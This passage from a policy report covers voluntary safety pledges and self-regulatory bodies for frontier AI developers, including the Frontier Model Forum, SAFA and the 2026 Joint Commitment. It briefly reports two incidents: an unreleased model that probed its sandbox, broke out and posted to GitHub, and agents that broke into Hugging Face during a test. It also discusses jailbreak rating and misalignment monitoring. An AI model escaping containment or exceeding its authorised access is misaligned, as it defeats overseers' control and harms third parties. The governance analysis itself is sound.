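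Under the courts' rulings, IAB Europe is not responsible for what vendors do with readers' profiles during and after the auctions, which leaves the largest privacy problem with the vendors. Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* notes that the Market Court did not directly address the duties of other companies in the system. The Belgian authority has made advertising technology an enforcement priority for 2026 to 2028. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* still found much of the market's innovation inconsistent with the aims of EU privacy law.

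## The Frontier Model Forum and voluntary AI safety pledges

The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body for frontier AI, has none of the powers that helped make IAB Europe answerable for its consent standard. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month that they and three other companies made safety promises to the White House. Companies have since signed further pledges in Seoul and Paris, and many have published their own safety policies.

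### Six members and a small budget

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's news list. Membership has not grown much since. The Forum's executive director named the same six companies in testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company some months behind the leaders can still qualify. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, have a review process that may delay or suspend a release, and fund the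 Forum for at least three years.

The Forum started slowly, hiring Meserole in October 2023 and its first other employee in March 2024, according to the tax return for its first year, which Siviq reproduces. It collected $2.0 million in membership dues that year and spent just over half, including about $202,000 on lawyers. Revenue rose to $3 million the next year, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Both totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 a member, with four members at first and six later. FINRA, the US stockbrokers' body, took in about 25 times as much in 2025 from fines alone.

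Each voting member of the Forum appoints one director. The annual report lists six directors, all employees of member companies, four of whom have job titles in policy or public affairs. The tax return lists four of the five directors at that time as independent, which in tax terms means roughly that the Forum did not pay them, but all four worked for its founding companies. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised an advisory board "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months. The annual report and the Forum's description of its governance mention only the members' board.

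### Research grants, advice and shared warnings

The Forum has paid for some useful research. Its founders and several philanthropists put $12 million into the AI Safety Fund, which gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grant helped fund the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone fix practical problems in virus research. Regulators, academics and any company's safety team can use the test, whether or not they helped pay for it, so a single firm would have had little reason to fund it alone.

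The Forum also publishes technical reports on how to test models for dangerous abilities, set risk limits and use outside assessors. These reports are advisory, and a member that ignores them breaks no rule. Its latest product is a method for rating jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Assessors score how much a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use, according to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

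Information sharing is harder to judge. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement covering security flaws in models, attempts to break into them, and dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities and used them to improve their safeguards. Outsiders can't check this because the exchange is confidential, for the good reason that a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers.

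The scheme also does not replace reporting accidents to a regulator. In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as a separate activity, in which companies notify an authority after something has gone wrong. Even voluntary sharing among competitors carries some antitrust risk. The Forum says its legal arrangements keep the sharing legal under competition law, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another.

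### No inspections and no penalties

The Frontier Model Forum's membership rules, annual report and *Our mission* page describe no power to inspect members, publish breaches or expel a company for unsafe conduct. The Forum could have used its entry tests to penalize members, since a company that stopped reviewing its models would no longer meet them, but it describes no second check after a company joins. If it considered removing a member, that member's own appointee would be on the board. The Forum is a voluntary body that does too little enforcement to count as an SRO.

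The Frontier Model Forum has never claimed to be a regulator, and as a research and coordination group it has done most of what its founders promised. It also has a policy against lobbying, so unlike the British and Australian lenders' associations, it leaves its members to make their own case to government. The risk is that politicians mistake it for a body that polices its members. Some members seem to want something stronger. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies were planning a separate body modelled on FINRA by September 2026.

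### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The text, White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments. Some are so loose that a company could hardly fail them, such as the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Others are specific enough to check, at least for someone with access to the company:

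- Publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety tests and their results.
- Give access to model weights only to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats.
- Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report flaws, or add AI to an existing scheme.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

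The July promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company could therefore release its best model yet without having to report on it if a competitor's model was stronger. The September version closed that gap by comparing each new model with the same company's most advanced one. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding law, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. The US government later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

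Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories came from a much wider area than the Forum's members and included China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets a deadline, which is rare in such pledges. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

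As written, this promise is much stricter than any in the White House text. But each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether they exceed those thresholds. Companies may bring in governments or outside evaluators "as appropriate", and may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 signatories. They asked, for example, whether a company had published its safety evaluations and whether it had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of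 company and question. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none earned all three points. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. The researchers counted public evidence, so a zero may mean that a company's security is poor or that it keeps the details private. Companies have some reason to keep them private, although five described part of their arrangements. Some of the 11 also build few models of their own, so the promise may barely have applied to them.

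Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made audio and images, but half of them made no such models and got all four points automatically. Those points are worth 13% of the total, as much as Apple's entire score. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a constructive step even when they also did something that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

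The scores therefore measure openness better than safety. The researchers blamed the design of the commitments, which created no way to monitor the companies. They recommended more precise promises and suggested that companies report after six months on what they had done, including whether they had changed anything because of the pledge.

### Why the Forum's members scored higher

The Forum's six members took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, a gap of about ten of the 30 questions. The study does not show that the Forum improves its members.

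The main reason is selection. The Forum admits companies with the resources to build frontier models and a public record of safety work, and the study's scores were based on much the same record. A company that already publishes its safety tests and hires outside experts to attack its models will score well and qualify for membership, even if joining changes nothing. The members are also among the richest firms on the list and have large staffs to write reports. Several of the others, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell business software.

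A minor flaw in the scoring accounts for about 3 of the 33 percentage points in the gap. One question was whether a company belonged to a forum that shared information on risks, and the researchers awarded that point largely for membership of the Frontier Model Forum.

Membership also overlaps with early signing, since all six members signed the White House commitments in the first round. The only other company in that round, Inflection, scored 37%, but this is weak evidence that membership matters more than early signing, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

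A fairer test would score each company before and after it joined. Amazon and Meta joined late enough to make this possible, but the study scored every company only once. King and Lenox, by contrast, could follow chemical plants over several years. The Forum may have helped its members, since it wrote guidance on the kinds of practices the study measured, but there is no good evidence yet on how much.

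### Safety frameworks and their revisions

By December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20, so eight, including IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, had missed the deadline or published nothing that METR counted.

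A framework normally names a dangerous ability and says what the company will do when a model acquires it. Anthropic's, for example, had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. A model that reached the threshold needed stronger safeguards. METR recorded what the 12 frameworks had in common:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
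|---|---|
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All 12 companies kept the right to revise their frameworks, but only six had conditions for halting both development and release, as the Seoul text asked. Cohere, a signatory, had neither condition and set no thresholds. When METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, only three existed, and all had halting conditions. As more companies published frameworks, the weaker ones left out these conditions, which are the most expensive promises to keep. The table records only whether a condition exists, so a vague one counts as much as a strict one.

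The leading companies have also revised their frameworks, and by the end of 2025 Google DeepMind was on version 3.0, Anthropic on 2.2 and OpenAI on its second version. Revising a framework isn't a breach, and some revisions are sensible because companies learn which tests work and new risks appear. Google DeepMind's third version, for example, covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

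Other changes made the promises easier to keep. OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision publicly. Anthropic's third version, from February 2026, narrowed the company's earlier promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

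The company is describing the free-rider problem, which it faces itself. The argument has some force, because a company that pauses alone loses a great deal and may not reduce the danger if its competitors catch up. But the companies knew they had competitors when they signed in Seoul, and their promise did not depend on what other firms did. If a company will stop only when its competitors also stop, the promise needs a body that can make all of them stop, and the Forum cannot do that.

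Law is beginning to require some of what companies had pledged voluntarily. METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A company can still revise its framework under such a law, but ignoring what it published becomes a legal risk as well as an embarrassment.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories, those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four research and civil-society groups also signed. Others can still add their names.

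The signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also promised to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a shared public repository. If they did, outsiders could compare companies directly instead of searching hundreds of documents, as Wang and colleagues had to.

The declaration also commits signatories to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This goes further than the Seoul text, which lets companies set their own thresholds, but it relies on governments to write the standards. Three of the best-known signatories, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, are American, and the US government did not sign.

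According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and Amazon did not sign, so only half of the Forum's members joined. China did not sign either. Some signatories, such as the video firm Synthesia, are not competing to build the most capable general-purpose models.

The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc points out that it sets no common risk limits. It also has no deadlines, whereas the Seoul promise had one, which made it possible to count the companies that missed it.

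## The 2026 plans for a frontier AI self-regulator

The Paris Call left national authorities to write safety standards. In the United States, companies and officials spent much of 2026 arguing about who should write them. Most of the proposals copied FINRA, the body that regulates US stockbrokers. By early December the leading developers had a plan for their own body and had made new promises to the White House, but no regulator backed the plan or the promises.

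### An April proposal and a June order

In April 2026 Mark Thomas, who had researched AI governance at Harvard Law School, proposed a supervised SRO for frontier AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), his article for the legal site Lawfare, explains the reasoning and gives a detailed design. Congress has already set up supervised SROs for futures trading, electricity reliability and horse racing, because industry insiders can write technical rules faster than civil servants. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, such as freedom to pay engineers $1 million a year, but says it has never done so.

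The government's first step was much weaker. In June President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for early access to new models. Developers would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Participation was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the reviewers look for or what happens when they find a problem.

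### Export controls and CAISI

On 12 June, within days of the order, the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) gives these dates and argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the June order had disclaimed one.

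Export controls are rules on sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. The Commerce Department can require a licence for such exports, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A company that offers a model online has customers and staff of many nationalities, which probably explains how an export rule could shut a model down completely.

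This was far more powerful than anything in the June order, and the department could use it without a new law. But the department had published no safety test that Anthropic could pass to get its models back. The restrictions on both companies ended through informal negotiations, and Thomas writes that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working. Losing its best models for 19 days gave Anthropic, and every competitor watching, a commercial reason to want a permanent body with known rules.

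The government also has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models before release, assesses foreign ones and helps to develop standards. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a part of the Commerce Department that writes standards but does not regulate. It has relevant expertise but cannot order a company to submit a model or change one. The Commerce Department therefore had an office that could test models and a separate power to stop them, but no public rule linked test results to decisions.

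CAISI also lacked stable leadership. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration replaced its first choice as director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Fall gave no public reason, but observers believed CAISI had lost influence in a struggle between departments over AI policy.

### Three company frameworks and the problem of who counts

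Three developers also set out ideas for federal oversight in June, according to Thomas. Google wanted a "FARO", a body modeled on FINRA. OpenAI argued that CAISI had the core expertise to build on. Anthropic's paper included a way to decide which companies the rules should cover, based on a combination of financial measures.

The choice of measure decides who pays for compliance and, in an SRO, who votes on the rules. A financial test is easy to apply from company accounts, but could miss a start-up with little revenue and a powerful model. Thomas would start with computing power and cover any developer of a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. That much computation would take about 39 days on 30,000 chips that each did 10^15 operations a second. In July, only a handful of models on the market had reached this threshold.

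Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a better training method can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. Thomas wants to replace it eventually with a test of what models can do. He would let the supervising agency set the threshold, because established companies have an interest in setting it to suit themselves, and designate companies that had obviously arranged their business to stay just below it.

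### Hassabis's design

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, posted an essay on social media proposing a US-led standards body for frontier AI under federal supervision. He told the news site Axios that the body should be running before the end of the year. Kahn describes the proposal's main parts.

The leading AI companies would fund the body. They can afford it, and it spares taxpayers, but it also gives each company some influence over the budget. If three companies paid equal shares and one left, the body would lose a third of its income. Thomas would instead put a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, including users of foreign models on American servers. If customers spent $200 billion a year on the services covered, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million. At his benchmark of $1 million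 per engineer, that would pay for 200 engineers, while the Frontier Model Forum's entire revenue in its second year would have paid for three.

The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, who publish models for others to download and modify. Kahn presumes the AI companies would also have seats. Hassabis had eminent scientists in mind, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Thomas thinks good judgement and experience of challenging managers' decisions matter more than scientific distinction, because the board would approve rules and settle disputes while its staff did the technical work. He also wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three.

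The body's staff would first develop benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. They would then test those models for safety and security, working with government agencies and laboratories when the tests involved national security. The most sensitive tests would probably concern cyberattacks and biological weapons, the two areas where Thomas says testers would need security clearances. Hassabis also wanted companies to publish a document describing each model, protect their systems against hackers and pay for safety research.

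Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit a model at least 30 days before release. The June order would give the government at most 30 days. A minimum gives testers time to do the work properly but delays developers more, and a company that waited a month alone could lose customers to competitors that did not.

Submission would therefore be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could require them for every model a company wanted to distribute in the United States, including foreign ones. Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the tests were effective, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the voluntary start as pragmatic but called for a precise plan for ending it. While submission was voluntary, the body would depend on the goodwill of companies that could leave, and a company that expected to do badly in compulsory tests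 could argue for years that the tests were not ready.

The proposal had unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Some of that support may have come from how little the plan required at first.

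### Controlling development as well as release

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for controls on how fast companies develop frontier models. Tests before release can't control that pace, so his proposal would require a stronger regulator than Hassabis's, with legal power over training and over companies' internal use of models.

An incident at OpenAI shows why the difference matters. In July the company described a powerful unreleased model that it had been testing internally in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no access to the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post the result of an experiment, and one of them named GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, broke out and posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI paused the deployment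 and built new safeguards. A test 30 days before a public release would have come too late to prevent this, because any harm would have happened during development.

A government regulator could have the power to inspect training and would not depend on the companies for money. The main argument against one is political control. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court held that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects any federal AI agency to follow the party in power. He would protect the SRO by letting only its own board remove board members. This may also make the SRO legally vulnerable, because Morgan's constitutional objection to FINRA would apply to it too.

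Thomas's own design falls between the two. His SRO would audit companies' work from the choice of training data to the monitoring of released models, and would test models that developers kept for internal use. Contested findings would go to a settlement process, with appeals to the board, the supervising agency and then a federal court. The agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. It would also handle the most serious breaches and could suspend a model or impose large fines for them.

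The choice between an SRO and an agency depends largely on whether companies or politicians are more likely to misuse control over the rules. The export-control episode supports the worry about politicians, since officials removed and restored a product without published criteria. But it also shows that the government can act against a frontier developer within days, which no industry body has done.

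### Why the federal plan stalled

Within a week of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would copy FINRA and report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising SROs, but Thomas points out that it has neither the technical staff nor the security clearances to judge tests of models' biological or hacking abilities. He would split CAISI and build the supervising agency from the part that tests models.

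The plan got as far as a draft executive order, which Stan reports did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an account of reporting by The Information, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The two accounts are consistent, though both rely on unnamed sources. Both men also had commercial reasons to oppose the order, since Meta would have faced rules shaped by its competitors and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains models.

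The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections, and the administration was not pressing for new rules.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The public was alarmed about AI safety at the time, after a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a security test. But Hassabis's essay had prompted the companies to begin talks before that month's alarm, according to a CNN report cited in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

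Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李, the companies planned for it to:

- support testing by third parties before companies deploy a model
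- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards
- decide who qualifies as an independent auditor of models and laboratories.

The third task could make the older pledges much more useful, because a common standard would define what counts as keeping the looser ones. The fourth task would matter most if companies had to use the auditors that SAFA approved.

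The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more, but nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. The group also had no agreed definition of a frontier model and no membership rules. The companies had not said what enforcement powers, if any, SAFA would have.

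According to the reports, only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are certain to be members. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or the many developers of open-source models, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA would write. A competitor could therefore be covered by rules it had no part in writing, although it could ignore them unless a law required it to comply.

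The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, had advised the White House on AI until June. Others under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a CAISI adviser who also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not contacted everyone it was considering.

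The companies had not announced a launch by early December, so SAFA is best described for now as a planned voluntary body. It would perform tasks like FINRA's, but without compulsory membership or supervision by the SEC. Under American constitutional law, a private body's rules cannot bind firms unless the government approves them, so SAFA could not make its standards compulsory on its own.

| Plan | Supervisor | Could a developer refuse to take part? | Position in early December 2026 |
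|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's SRO | An agency built from part of CAISI | No, once Congress had passed a law | Proposal only |
| Hassabis's standards body | The federal government | Yes at first, no later | Partial model for SAFA |
| The Treasury plan | The SEC | Not reported | Stalled |
| SAFA | None | Yes, unless a law changed this | Not launched |

Thomas suggests a way to give a body like SAFA some official standing before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing defence supplies, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from competition law. CAISI would approve the standards, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that met them. Companies could still decline, but they would lose government customers. That would be a modest penalty for a company with hundreds of millions of users but more serious for a developer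 that relies on defence contracts.

### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

Five days after the report on SAFA, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met Trump and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. SpaceX replaces xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in later lists. Meta and Nvidia signed after their chief executives had opposed the regulator. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

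Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the four parts as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, each company promised controls to monitor what its models can do and how well they follow their makers' intentions, and to stop them from hacking into technical systems. Each company would also give the staff who oversee its models enough authority to do the job. Outside auditors would assess the company, and an independent committee of its board would review progress reports.

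Auditors and board committees are standard parts of financial regulation, and the 2023 White House commitments had nothing like them. But each company hires its own auditor and writes the controls that the auditor examines.

Neither the White House nor the companies announced any way of enforcing the commitment. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. The FTC might also have a role, since it can sue companies that break public promises, as it could under the online advertising codes. But it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise of "robust internal controls" unless the promise were much more specific.

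### A task force and its deadlines

The White House then set up a body to follow up on the pledges. On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120-day clock started with the charter, it would end in mid-February 2027.

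On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which the September text lacked. The list comes from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
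| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check on progress |

The dates show which companies have missed a deadline, as the Seoul deadline did. They also come from a government body whose leaders could make trouble for a company that ignored them, although the pledges are voluntary. The tasks are easy. A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract, because the audit itself has no deadline, and it only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting.

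The companies also have to choose their auditors before anyone has decided who is qualified. Deciding that was one of SAFA's planned tasks, but SAFA may not exist until 2027. One company could reasonably pick a specialist such as METR, and another a large accounting firm with little experience of testing models, and their audits would be hard to compare. If SAFA later set a standard for auditors, some companies might have to replace an auditor they had just hired.

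### Congress

A statute could make any of these plans compulsory, but no such statute was close to passing in the autumn of 2026. Trump opposed federal legislation on AI safety, and Duball describes the September commitment as a stopgap while Congress was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". Zuckerberg told reporters that the commitment was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

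State legislatures have acted in the meantime, mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. California's requirement that large developers follow their published safety frameworks is one of the few state rules aimed at frontier models. Private lawsuits may also set some limits. A class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud law in the Hugging Face break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. Before its stock-market launch, Anthropic warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products, partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

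## Which failure patterns frontier AI bodies show

By early December 2026, the frontier AI industry's bodies and pledges had shown four of the seven failure patterns. It was too early to judge the other three.

| Failure pattern | Earlier cases that show it | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Partial coverage | Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), Britain's Peer-to-Peer Finance Association, Japan's crypto exchange association | Shown |
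| No penalty | Responsible Care, Virtual Commodity Association, Peer-to-Peer Finance Association | Shown |
| Self-checking | Responsible Care, Crypto Rating Council, NAI | Shown |
| Fading threat of law | NAI, Crypto Rating Council | Too early to say |
| Founder misconduct | Virtual Commodity Association (through Gemini), Peer-to-Peer Finance Association (through RateSetter) | Too early to say |
| Slow rule-making | Japan's crypto exchange association, Do Not Track, NAI | Shown |
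| Cartel exposure | Indonesian lenders' association, GARM | Too early to say |

### Coverage and penalties

Frontier developers now have four overlapping arrangements: the Frontier Model Forum, the Paris Call, the Joint Commitment signed at the White House, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all four. Google stayed out of the Paris Call, Meta and Microsoft are each in two, and no Chinese developer has joined the Forum, the Joint Commitment or SAFA.

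It is less clear that the outsiders are the dangerous firms. The incidents below all happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, but these two companies search for incidents and publish many of them. A developer that did neither would appear to have had fewer incidents than it did.

An American self-regulator backed by statute could reach some of the outsiders. Thomas wants Congress to bar cloud companies from offering a foreign model until the self-regulator has certified it. For models that anyone can download, the American firm deploying the model would pay for the tests and swear that it had not weakened the safeguards. He concedes that a determined user could still obtain a foreign model, but expects the rules to cover most business use, which is most of the volume. The users not covered would include people who want a model for an attack.

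No industry body has penalized a company for breaking or loosening a promise. In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed ways he thought Anthropic had fallen short. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list with a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected to Anthropic dropping its promise to slow or stop on its own, and to a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains no binding rules on the models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed things that had cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and support for a stronger version of California's safety law than the one that passed.

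Both lists can be accurate. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible. Anthropic's position is close to DuPont's in the chemical industry, where DuPont gained enough from a good reputation to spend money whatever its competitors did. But DuPont belonged to Responsible Care, whose members still improved no faster than outsiders. A company that takes on costs voluntarily can also drop them, and in Anthropic's case the only consequence so far has been criticism.

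### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports estimating how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), covers models up to mid-July. Its misalignment section contains an internal risk assessment, followed by a review of that assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude. This is self-checking, but Anthropic also let METR, a non-profit evaluator, look at the work.

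In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

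A low rating based on limited capability lasts only until the models improve. The reviewers in effect agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of its reasoning.

The terms of the review were also restrictive. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

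METR had deeper access to Anthropic for its next assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

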